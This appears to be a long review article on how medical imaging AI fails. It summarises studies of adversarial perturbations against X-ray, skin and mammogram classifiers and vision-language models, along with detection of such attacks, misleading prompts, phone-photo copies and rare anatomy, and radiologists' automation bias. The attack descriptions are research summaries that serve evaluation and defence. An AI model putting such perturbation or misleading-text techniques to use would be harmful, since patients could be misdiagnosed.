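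The researchers then tried a targeted attack that pushed the model's reading of each X-ray towards diseases that rarely occur alongside the one it had named. Top-three accuracy for the model trained on all three collections fell from 32.1% to 11.1%. This attack was more successful and more dangerous, since confusing two unrelated diseases is more likely to lead to the wrong treatment.

Ghamizi and colleagues misreport one of Ma and colleagues' findings. They write that vulnerability seemed to decrease with more labels, but Ma's figures show it increasing. Elsewhere in the paper, Ghamizi and colleagues argue that two-label tests make models look more robust than they are, which agrees with Ma's figures.

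### Whether attacked scans are easier to detect

If medical classifiers are easy to attack, being able to detect the attacks may partly compensate. Ma and colleagues trained detectors on the numbers that clean and attacked medical images produced in a classifier's inner layers. When tested on new images, the detectors could usually recognise the attacked ones, even when the picture looked normal.

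The two best kinds of detector had AUCs between 98.7% and 100% for every attack and all three image types. For everyday photographs, the researchers again rely on earlier papers rather than their own tests, and in those papers such detectors often scored below 80% against some attacks. The other two kinds of medical detector were less consistent, and one scored only 64.8% on skin images after the one-step attack, lower than the figure cited for photographs.

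Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the attack's effects inside the network. In a photograph of a cat, the attack moved the classifier's attention from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In the medical images, it moved attention from the diseased area to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. The disturbance stood out because the network's internal patterns for clean medical images were simple.

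Detectors trained on the one-step attack or on PGD recognised the other attacks with AUCs of 100%. This test is easier than it sounds, because all four attacks follow the same gradients. Ma and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks, although they suggest that altering the diseased area might keep the network's internal values normal.

An attacker could also use a smaller change. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues report that, at a PGD budget of 0.004, a detector correctly classified 100% of CT and mammogram images and 90.0% of MRI images. Detection was accurate when the change exceeded certain sizes, but in the earlier cancer experiment, a budget of 0.002 left the classifiers wrong on about three scans in four.

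Ma and colleagues expected invisible attacks to have very limited impact where medical experts are involved, but they didn't test that with any clinicians.

### Colour, greyscale and vision-language models

For vision-language models, the available evidence suggests a different conclusion from Ma's. The query-based attack was consistently weaker when it could change only brightness, which *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* attributes to the attacker having fewer independent choices.

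A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Suppose a simple model multiplies them by weights r, g and b. If the attacker can change each number separately by up to ε, the largest effect from that pixel is:

ε × (|r| + |g| + |b|)

If the attacker has to change all three together, the largest effect is:

ε × |r + g + b|

A brightness change, which shifts all three colour channels equally, can never move the score more than a colour attack, which can shift each channel separately by up to the same limit, ε. With channel weights of 0.03, −0.02 and −0.01, for example, the colour attack can move the score by 0.06ε, but a brightness change has no effect because the weights sum to zero.

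An X-ray file normally stores one brightness value per pixel. If a model expects colour, software can copy that value into three identical channels. An attacker who alters the image after this conversion can add faint tints, but one who alters the hospital file can change only the brightness. Ma's X-ray classifier also took three channels, so the attack may have used tints that a greyscale file couldn't store, unless the researchers restricted it.

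This is a reason to expect greyscale scans to be harder to attack than colour photographs, all else being equal. But the query-based study did not test that expectation, because it compared two kinds of change using only medical images.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that attacks developed for everyday photographs are less effective in medicine because the marks are conspicuous on greyscale images and others with few colours. They compared MedFocusLeak with five such attacks by scoring how similar the altered images were to the originals. FOA-Attack scored only 0.59, compared with 0.85 for MedFocusLeak, which fits their argument. But another of the five, AttackVLM, scored 0.83, so an attack developed for photographs doesn't have to distort a scan much more than a specialised one.

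The older attacks were also fairly effective on medical images. When they were used on QwenVL, GPT-4 gave them average ratings of 0.59 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for MedFocusLeak. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test the older attacks on everyday photographs, so it isn't clear whether they work less well on medical images.

Their argument and Ma's claim could both be right. The model might fail after a smaller change to a scan than to a photograph, even if a change of any given size is easier to see on the scan. An attacker who wants to stay hidden cares whether the smallest change that works is visible on that image.

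Hanif and colleagues write that medical vision-language models remain vulnerable, much like general-purpose ones, but they give no side-by-side figures. Because a hospital might use either kind of model to read a scan, this comparison doesn't show whether attacks succeed more often on scans than on everyday photographs.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

To find out whether the type of image affects how often attacks succeed, researchers would have to keep six other conditions equal or correct for them. The two studies that compare scans with photographs leave different conditions uncontrolled.

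| Condition | Ma and colleagues | Joel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Photograph figure from another paper | Same design, trained separately |
| Attack | Any wrong answer on scans, a chosen one on photographs | Same |
| Budget | Compared across papers | Same numbers, on rescaled pixels |
| Resolution | Similar, according to the authors | Unclear after resizing |
| Answer choices | 2 to 4, against up to 1,000 | 2, against 10 |
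| Starting accuracy | 84% to 94% on medical images, none given for photographs | 75% to 94% on scans, 86% on photographs |

The number of answer choices changes what a given accuracy means. If an attack made a model guess at random, accuracy would fall to 50% with two choices and 10% with ten. The second result would look worse, even though the attack had the same effect on the model.

Starting accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy to 40% on two sets of 100 images. The model originally answered 95 of the photographs correctly and 70 of the scans. If no wrong answer becomes right, the attack success rates are:

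Photographs: (95 − 40) / 95 = 58%

Scans: (70 − 40) / 70 = 43%

The final accuracy is identical, but the attack has changed a larger share of the correct answers on photographs. Now suppose there are only two choices and every originally wrong answer becomes right, as seems to have happened in the cancer experiment. Five photographs and 30 scans switch from wrong to right. To end at 40 correct answers, the attack must have made 60 correct answers wrong in each set, so it now succeeds more often on scans (86%) than on photographs (63%). Researchers can't tell from the accuracies alone which case occurred, so they have to record what happened to each image.

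*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a preprint about four sets of medical images, reports success rates from 52.8% on chest X-rays to 95.4% on skin images for attacks on conventional image networks through a substitute model. These figures can't serve as misdiagnosis rates or establish that X-rays are much safer. The networks had learned only from everyday photographs, with no further training on the medical tasks, and the success rate counts every image misclassified after the attack. Many of those answers would presumably have been wrong anyway. Raising the maximum pixel change sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, barely changed the rates, as would be expected if most of the errors were there from the start.

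A fair comparison would be relatively easy to run on VLMs. Researchers could choose one open model and write two-choice questions about everyday photographs and scans, such as whether a photograph contains a dog or whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax. They would resize all the images to the same dimensions and select questions that the model answers correctly with similar confidence. Then they could run the same number of PGD steps on each image at a range of perturbation limits and count how many correct answers change at each limit. They would also test random noise of the same size to measure how many answers change without a deliberate attack.

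It would help to test each photograph in both colour and grey, limiting the attacker to brightness changes on the grey copies and the scans. If changes of about the same size caused errors on the grey photographs and the scans, colour would account for any difference between the scans and the original photographs. If smaller changes still caused errors on the scans, researchers could repeat the test on a model with different medical training before concluding that scans are easier to attack.

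## Failures without an attacker: phone copies and rare anatomy

A model can also misread a scan that nobody has altered to deceive it. The scan may be a poor copy, such as a phone photograph of a screen, or the patient's anatomy may be unusual. Some researchers call such images "adversarial" too, but a model's errors on them don't show how well it would withstand an attack. The evidence in this section comes from tests on collected images, not from routine care.

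### What a consumer copy leaves out

A consumer copy is a phone photograph, screenshot or compressed export of a medical image. A screenshot of a CT scan usually contains one slice out of perhaps several hundred, without the patient's earlier scans or the file header. A copy may also be less sharp than the original, because a monitor 1,080 pixels high can't show every row of a larger X-ray at once, and a better phone camera can't recover the missing rows. The camera may add glare, tilt, blur and moiré, a pattern of lines that appears in photographs of screens. Cropping can remove the left or right marker, and JPEG compression discards fine detail.

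The copy usually has fewer shades of grey as well. A 12-bit hospital image has 2¹² = 4,096 levels, and an ordinary 8-bit image has 2⁸ = 256. The simplest conversion divides each level by 16 and drops the remainder:

new level = ⌊old level / 16⌋

Software can instead convert only the display window, the range of levels that the viewer spreads from black to white. For a window from 864 to 1,264, which suits the organs of the abdomen, the conversion is:

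new level = 255 × (old level − 864) / 400

Levels below 864 become black (0) and levels above 1,264 become white (255). The levels in this table are invented but realistic for a CT scan.

| Tissue | Original, 12-bit | Whole range, 8-bit | Abdominal window, 8-bit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Healthy liver | 1,084 | 67 | 140 |
| Tumour in the liver | 1,072 | 67 | 133 |
| Healthy lung | 174 | 10 | 0 |
| Hazy patch in the lung | 424 | 26 | 0 |

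Converting the whole range makes the liver tumour disappear but keeps the hazy patch in the lung. The abdominal window keeps the tumour but turns the whole lung black. A radiologist with the original file can switch between windows, but a model given a screenshot gets only the window shown on the screen.

Researchers often test general-purpose models on copies of this kind. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, gave models single slices of CT and MRI scans and shrank larger images to at most 1,024 pixels on the longer side. *Flexing ChatGPT-4o's Diagnostic Muscle*, a test on X-rays of children's elbows, lists as a limitation its use of JPEG images instead of the hospital's DICOM files. Scores from such tests may not apply to a product that receives the full file.

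### The same X-rays as files and as phone photographs

To measure the effect of copying, researchers need both the original and a copy of each case. Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2020) built such a collection, *CheXphoto*, by photographing chest X-rays on a monitor. A phone on a tripod photographed 10,507 X-rays automatically, and the researchers changed the room, lighting, phone position or screen finish between batches. For the test set, a physician used a hand-held iPhone to photograph 668 X-rays from 500 patients.

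Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXternal*, ran eight chest X-ray classifiers on those 668 X-rays and on the photographs, without retraining them. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four kinds of outcome:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. If software examines 20 diseased and 80 healthy people, finds 16 of the diseased people and raises 8 false alarms, its MCC is 0.66. Missing one more diseased person would lower it to 0.62.

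The table gives the average MCC of the eight classifiers for each finding.

| Finding | Digital X-ray | Phone photograph | Drop (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enlarged heart | 0.643 | 0.580 | 0.063 (0.036 to 0.084) |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.621 | 0.571 | 0.049 (0.020 to 0.070) |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | 0.336 | 0.316 | 0.020 (−0.011 to 0.047) |
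| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.587 | 0.574 | 0.012 (−0.016 to 0.041) |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.550 | 0.556 | −0.006 (−0.039 to 0.033) |

The photographs clearly hurt performance on two of the five findings. The paper reports an average drop of 0.036, about the effect of the one extra missed patient in the example above, though the plain means of the five findings give a drop of 0.028. Either drop is small compared with the losses from deliberate attacks.

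Two earlier analyses also found small losses. *CheXphotogenic* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the eight classifiers' average AUC fell from 87.1% to 85.6%. *CheXpedition* (Rajpurkar, 2020) reports a fall from 92.4% to 91.6% for ten classifiers from the same competition. These tests overlap heavily, so they are not three independent confirmations.

Three of the eight classifiers did significantly worse on photographs of X-rays than radiologists did on the originals. The radiologists never read the photographs, so it isn't clear whether they would have handled the glare and tilt better.

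The photographs were also fairly good. The physician had only five seconds for each one, but kept the phone steady and the lungs centred. A patient photographing an X-ray film held up to a window will probably take a worse one. CheXphoto also includes photographs of films, but they show other patients, so researchers can't pair them with the digital X-rays in the test.

Software may be able to repair some of the damage. *Image Projective Transformation Rectification with Synthetic Data for Smartphone-captured Chest X-ray Photos* (2022) describes a program that straightens tilted photographs, which its developers tested on 234 of the paired X-rays. *VisionCAD* (2025) proposes that hospitals routinely photograph scans on screen to get them to AI software, because this avoids connecting the software to the hospital's systems. If hospitals do this, clinicians will also rely on AI readings of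 photographs.

### Checking that the model uses the picture

The classifiers in CheXternal received only the image. A VLM also receives a question, so it might do equally well on originals and photographs because it relies mostly on the question and makes little use of the image.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested whether models use the image by replacing every X-ray with random noise or with the same photograph of a cat. LLaVA-Med-7B kept all its correct answers, and Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87.1% of them. With no image at all, the Mistral model kept 86.0% of its correct answers but answered "yes" to only 1.6% of questions about whether a finding was present, so nearly all of the answers it kept must have been cases where "no" was right. Gemma-4-26B responded more sensibly and often refused to answer because the picture showed no chest.

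A test comparing a model's scores on original images and on phone photographs of them also needs a condition in which the model receives an irrelevant picture, such as a cat. If its score barely changes with the irrelevant picture, a small drop on phone photographs isn't evidence that it reads them well.

Paired tests of VLMs on phone photographs are hard to find. *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) made a related comparison of how medical models read CT, X-ray and MRI images before and after researchers added defects such as blur from a moving patient. The models usually did worse on the degraded images, but these defects imitate problems in the scanner, not in a phone camera. For skin, the equivalent test would compare a phone picture of a mole with a dermoscopy image of the same mole. Güler and colleagues' attack on newer models doesn't provide this comparison because it used only dermoscopy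 images.

### Whether copying removes an attack

A phone photograph shifts, blurs and resizes the pixels, which might destroy a finely computed perturbation. Experiments on similar changes have had mixed results. Adding noise made the MedFocusLeak attack less effective, but blurring made Gabriel and Yusuf's classifier less accurate under attack. These experiments used altered image files, not photographs of attacked scans on a screen, so they don't show whether a perturbation would still work after being photographed.

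Resizing protected one part of the skin cancer system that Paul and colleagues studied, because it made the attacker's letters too small to read. Larger text would presumably survive resizing, and so would a forged tumour, because a photograph clear enough to show a real tumour would also show a forged one.

For each scan, a direct test would need the clean file, the attacked file and a photograph of each. Photographs cause errors of their own, so researchers should attribute an error to the attack only when the model reads the photograph of the clean scan correctly and the photograph of the attacked scan incorrectly.

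### Scans that people send to chatbots

Phillips and colleagues describe doctors sending each other photographs of X-rays through services such as WhatsApp to get a second opinion. A clinician still reads those images, but someone who uploads a scan to a general chatbot may get an answer that no clinician checks.

AuntMinnie's *LLMs excel at scoliosis detection on spine x-rays* covers a test of five public chatbots on 171 spine X-rays and 200 MRI slices. The models detected scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, with up to 94% accuracy, but had difficulty identifying narrowing of the spinal canal on MRI. The researchers thought the models might help teach patients about simple spine conditions, but wrote that they need to become substantially more accurate before patients use them widely. In the elbow test, ChatGPT-4o also had high overall accuracy and reliably recognised normal X-rays,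 but the sample was small and came from one hospital.

Both tests concerned conditions the researchers had chosen in advance. A patient is more likely to ask what is wrong, and may send a poor photograph of whichever slice was on the screen. Neither test measured how many people upload their scans or how many then see a doctor. The second number matters more for safety, because a false all-clear could persuade someone to cancel an appointment.

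People may also upload several images at once. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) had three leading VLMs describe a synthetic clinical photograph, first alone and then with a mismatched X-ray. With the X-ray present, the models sometimes described findings in the photograph that weren't there. The pairing was meant to cause confusion, but a patient could create the same problem by asking about a rash and an old chest X-ray in one message. Another language model judged the descriptions, and the test didn't measure effects on patients.

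### Extra fingers and fused kidneys

Even a perfect copy of an image won't help if the model answers as if every patient had ordinary anatomy. Mayer and colleagues tested 25 VLMs and three medical students on 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy, including X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound and photographs. The questions were simple, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on.

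| Reader | Correct on typical anatomy | Correct on rare anatomy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% |
| Average of the 25 models | 71% | 28% |

GPT-5 had the best score on rare anatomy but was still wrong more than half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score on typical anatomy but was right on only a quarter of the rare cases. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

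The models seem to have relied on typical anatomy instead of what the image showed. They answered five in 74% of cases where a patient had more than five fingers on a hand, and reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases where the kidneys had fused into one organ.

An ordinary test set would hardly reveal failures on rare anatomy. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys join at the lower end. If that were the only exception, a program that ignored the image and always reported two separate kidneys would be right 99.8% of the time.

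Larger models, warnings and an "unsure" option had little effect. In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy on rare anatomy was 25.0% for the model with 2 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and 25.9% for the one with 235 billion. The researchers warned eight models that the image might show a rare case. Seven of them improved, by 4 to 14 points, and one got 6 points worse. When the models could answer "unsure", they did so on only 2.5% of the rare cases.

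The comparison is less closely paired than the one in CheXternal because the images of typical and rare anatomy came from different people. The medical students' accuracy fell by only 8 points, so the rare images are unlikely to have been much harder to see. Results for single conditions are uncertain because some variants have very few images. The question about the heart, for example, had four rare cases.

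On a small set of treatment questions, Mayer and colleagues found the gap reversed, with three models doing better on rare anatomy than on typical anatomy. This was apparently because they tended to choose the more cautious option, which was right for the rare cases and wrong for the typical ones. They could choose the right treatment without recognising the anatomy, so their treatment answers would be a poor guide to whether they had read the image.

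### When the question suggests the answer

A model's expectations can also come from the wording of the question. *Med-R²* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind the 2019 study of medical classifiers) tested 14 VLMs on CT and MRI images using neutral questions, helpful questions with cues to the right answer, and misleading questions with false hints.

On the task of detecting abnormalities, GPT-5.2-thinking answered 88.4% of the helpful questions correctly, 44.2% of the neutral ones and 27.1% of the misleading ones. The neutral score suggests that much of its 88.4% came from the hints. Most of the other models also did best with help and worst when misled. GPT-4o was an exception, scoring 41.0%, 55.1% and 51.0% in the same order.

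The researchers wrote the false hints on purpose, but a hospital could produce similar ones by accident. A doctor who suspects the wrong disease may name it in the request for the scan, and the software may pass that request to the model. Similarly, when Mayer and colleagues gave models a false expectation of rare anatomy, the models began to fail on typical images instead.

### Hard images and attacked images

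Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the term "natural adversarial" for unaltered images that are easy for people but difficult for models. An image of a hand with an extra finger fits that description. An attacker searches for a change that will make a particular model fail on a particular image, whereas the extra finger occurs without anyone trying to exploit a model.

The two kinds of test measure different quantities. Let wrong(x) be 1 if the model misreads image x and 0 if it reads it correctly. Then:

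natural error rate = average over patients of wrong(x)

error rate under attack = average over patients of [ maximum over δ of wrong(x + δ) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

An attacker can always leave an image unchanged (δ = 0), so if the attacker makes the best possible choice every time, the error rate under attack can't be lower than the natural error rate. The natural rate sets no upper limit on the rate under attack. The error rate on a benchmark of rare anatomy isn't even a lower limit for ordinary patients, because half the benchmark's images show conditions that most people don't have.

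Models that make fewer natural errors can be easier to attack, as the standard fine-tuning in Pramana and colleagues' experiment showed. In *Aloe-Vision*, Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch when testing models with misleading text. GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.5V both classified 70.2% of unaltered images correctly, but when the prompt suggested a wrong label, GPT-5.2 scored 38.5% and GLM-4.5V 21.0%. Lingshu-7B scored highest on unaltered images, at 78.8%, but only 1.2% when the image contained a false caption. HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B fell from 59.1% to 22.7% with misleading text. Random guessing would have scored about 42%, so all four models did worse than chance when misled.

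Guasch-Martí and colleagues also showed that training can improve a model's resistance to misleading text much more than its ordinary accuracy. They gave their own 72-billion-parameter model extra training on bone X-rays with misleading text, then tested it on other medical images. With a false caption in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 8.2% to 51.0%, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose only from 63.0% to 66.6%. Training a model to resist false text probably wouldn't teach it to recognise a fused kidney. Developers would need more images of unusual anatomy for that.

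## What clinicians do when an automated finding is wrong

If software reports two kidneys where a scan shows one fused organ, the radiologist can correct the mistake before signing the report. In reader experiments, radiologists often let wrong output stand, and on some images they did worse with the software than alone. Most of these experiments used stored mammograms, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Some of the evidence that software helps on average comes from working screening clinics.

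### Automation bias and sensible trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in clinical software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects diagnosis. The bias can lead clinicians to miss a disease that the software also missed (an error of omission) or to accept a finding that the software wrongly marked (an error of commission). Brady and colleagues describe the opposite tendency, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject the software's output.

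Agreeing with a tool that is usually right is sensible, but one of its answers can be much more reliable than the other. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, estimated this difference for software that looks for brain aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. They assumed that 2% of patients have an aneurysm and took a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5% from earlier research. Those rates give the following results for 10,000 patients.

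| Software's output | Aneurysm | No aneurysm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mark | 182 | 1,617 |
| No mark | 18 | 8,183 |

Only about 10% of the marked patients have an aneurysm (182 of 1,799). Kim and colleagues give 11.3%, but that is the number of true marks divided by the number of false ones. Of the unmarked patients, 99.8% have no aneurysm, but 18 do. A radiologist should therefore be sceptical of a mark and fairly reassured by its absence.

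How much the absence of a mark should change a radiologist's mind depends on what they have already seen on the scan:

odds of disease after = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Suppose one radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of an aneurysm, and another thinks there is a 95% chance. If the software marks nothing, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, the first radiologist's estimate should fall to just under 10% and the second's to about 67%. The first could reasonably drop the finding, but if the second did so, it would be automation bias.

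An experiment that records only the final answer can't distinguish clinicians misled by the software from those who would have made the same mistake alone. In a simulation with trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the software's wrong suggestion, a definition that includes both groups. Having the same people read the same images without the software helps to tell them apart.

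In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents gave a fairly even mix of reasons for changing a rating. Sometimes the software had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the software was the main reason. The software is meant to point out overlooked findings, but readers who become more confident without looking at the image again could miss an error.

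### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Categories 1 and 2 are benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 point to cancer. For each image, the radiologists saw a category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the product didn't exist and the researchers had simulated its output.

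The first ten suggestions were all correct so that the system would seem credible. A tool with only 70% accuracy would give ten correct answers in a row less than 3% of the time, so the radiologists had some reason to trust this one. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
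|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the automated suggestion was wrong. The three experience groups were almost equally accurate when it was right, so a hospital that monitored its radiologists only on those cases would hardly notice the difference between them.

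In the experiment that RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes, the radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so neither column measures their unaided accuracy. Correct suggestions may have widened the gap by raising the first column. For example, if the inexperienced readers would have rated 65% of the images correctly alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 45. The 12 images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others.

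HealthDay (2023) reports that inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the two more experienced groups to follow a suggested category that was too high, which is an error of commission. Rating a 1 as a 2 probably changes nothing for the patient, but rating a 4 as a 2 could delay a cancer diagnosis.

Sánchez points out that software in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and concludes that the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in routine screening. The review also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from a human expert. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

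Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested smaller errors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with the help of software, and the researchers had shifted the software's recommendation by one category in 30% of cases. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before making their own decision. When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct first answer to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

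Reading the image first therefore seems to have given little protection, although the two rates aren't quite comparable because the second excludes radiologists whose first answer was wrong. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, still recommends reading first as the easiest way to avoid anchoring on the software's answer. It also leaves a record of the radiologist's initial opinion, which a hospital could use to find out how often radiologists give up correct findings.

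Both rates fell to about 17% when radiologists used heat maps of the areas that influenced the software. But every radiologist used the heat maps last, after reading the same mammograms twice, so familiarity with the images or the software may explain part of the improvement.

### Cancers the software missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested readers on real errors made by Lunit's commercial mammography software. Their full results appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the software. Six weeks later they read them again with the software's marks, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The software had marked the cancer in 26 cases and missed it in 14. In the 20 healthy cases, it had raised a false alarm in 14 and correctly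 marked nothing in six.

On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) when they read alone to 39% (five or six) when they used the software. These were errors of omission, and the first round had shown that experienced readers could see most of these cancers.

The readers were more accurate with the software on the 14 healthy cases where it raised a false alarm. Their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so a typical reader correctly cleared three of the 14 women when reading alone and five or six with the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the example of a healthy mammogram on which the software put three false marks. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it when reading alone, but only two did with the software. The software scored its marks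 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

The readers may also have looked at the marked spots and seen nothing wrong. Or they may have become less willing to recall women in the second round, whatever the software had marked. That alone would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. It would also have made them miss more of the 26 cancers that the software had marked, so their sensitivity on those cases would help to distinguish the explanations.

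All the readers used the software in the second round, so its effect is harder to separate from that of anything else that changed between the rounds. Memory is an unlikely cause of the extra missed cancers, since remembering a case should help. But the readers may have approached the test differently the second time. If half of them had started with the software, the researchers could have checked whether the order mattered.

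The selection of cases also limits the result. The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, far more often than in ordinary screening, because the researchers deliberately added cases it got wrong. The mammograms of healthy women in this group must have looked suspicious to people too, since the readers wrongly recalled most of those women even without the software's help. With only 14 cancers in the key group, one changed decision moves a reader's sensitivity by about seven percentage points. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) also acknowledges that the study tested only one vendor's software and that the readers had little experience with AI.

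A study of a larger set of mammograms found a similar pattern. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested an earlier use of Lunit's software on 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists read the mammograms in pairs and discussed any that either had flagged, first without the software and then with it. With the software, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The software alone had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, so the radiologists' results had moved towards its balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

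The software was set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The radiologists had apparently adapted to a set of images in which half the women had cancer, and they flagged many more women than the software did. Using the software then led them to flag fewer. With it, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it, and found 16 they had missed without it.

The two readers in each pair changed an answer from positive to negative 168 times, and 111 of those changes were correct. If they had never changed a positive answer to agree with the software, they would have avoided 57 missed cancers at this stage but raised 111 more false alarms. The radiologists mostly deferred to the software on findings they were unsure about. They dropped 30% to 48% of the findings they had put in BI-RADS category 3, but almost none of those they had called definitely malignant.

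Two of the three radiologists also co-wrote the paper, and the reading with software again came after the reading without it. The two studies still make it likely that experienced readers miss some visible cancers when software gives no warning, but their designs are too similar to rule out that reading order contributed to both results.

### Where the readers looked

Taib and colleagues recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one place. On cancers that the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the software and 0.47 without it. On healthy mammograms with a false alarm, fixations were slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Correct output made no difference to either measure.

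Eye tracking showed that the readers' visual search had contracted, but the change seems too small to explain the missed cancers, although Pesapane writes that it does. Readers made about one fixation fewer over a 30-second reading, yet the typical reader missed nearly half of the cancers they had found when reading alone. A reader can miss a tumour by never looking at it, by looking too briefly to recognise it, or by examining it and deciding that it is harmless. Fewer fixations might explain the first kind of miss, but the software could affect the reader's judgement in the third without changing where anyone looked.

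Software can also help radiologists look in the right place. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes an eye-tracking study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, in which 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With the software, the radiologists were more accurate overall and spent more time looking at real lesions. Gommers suggests that the software's low scores helped them move quickly through normal cases and that high scores prompted a second look.

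That behaviour is useful if the score is right, but a low score on a mammogram with cancer would encourage the reader to move on too soon. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) notes that Gommers' readers looked at less of the breast when they had the software. In the paper's small test on chest X-rays, marks led the readers to the disease sooner but made the whole reading take longer. So the effect on visual search seems to depend on the task or the display.

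### False alarms on brain scans

The software in Kim and colleagues' experiment caused errors of commission, mainly among beginners. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms in 20 MRI examinations of the brain's arteries, once alone and once with the commercial software. Ten of the examinations had at least one false mark, and none included an aneurysm that the software had missed. Each radiologist read half the cases with the software in the first session and the other half with it in the second, at least four weeks later, which avoids the fixed order of Taib's experiment.

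The researchers first gave the radiologists five examples in which the software was right, then told them to look at its marks before the original images. The table covers only the places the software wrongly marked, with 30 ratings per group. "Certainly absent" was the most confident of four possible answers.

| Readers | Aneurysm "certainly absent", alone → with software | Follow-up MRI recommended, alone → with software |
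|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 |

The inexperienced radiologists, who had worked in brain imaging for a year or less, became much less sure that healthy arteries were healthy, and they recommended 12 more MRI scans. The changes in the other two groups were small enough to be due to chance.

The same beginners also gained the most from the software. The share of aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although that difference could be due to chance. Across all nine radiologists, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136.

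A radiologist may also act on a false mark without believing it. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Clearer rules on liability might prevent the extra scan in these cases, but showing the radiologist why the mark is wrong wouldn't.

Many of the readers trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. Kim and colleagues think radiologists could therefore overlook more aneurysms when the software misses them. Taib's results support that concern, though they involve a different disease and product.

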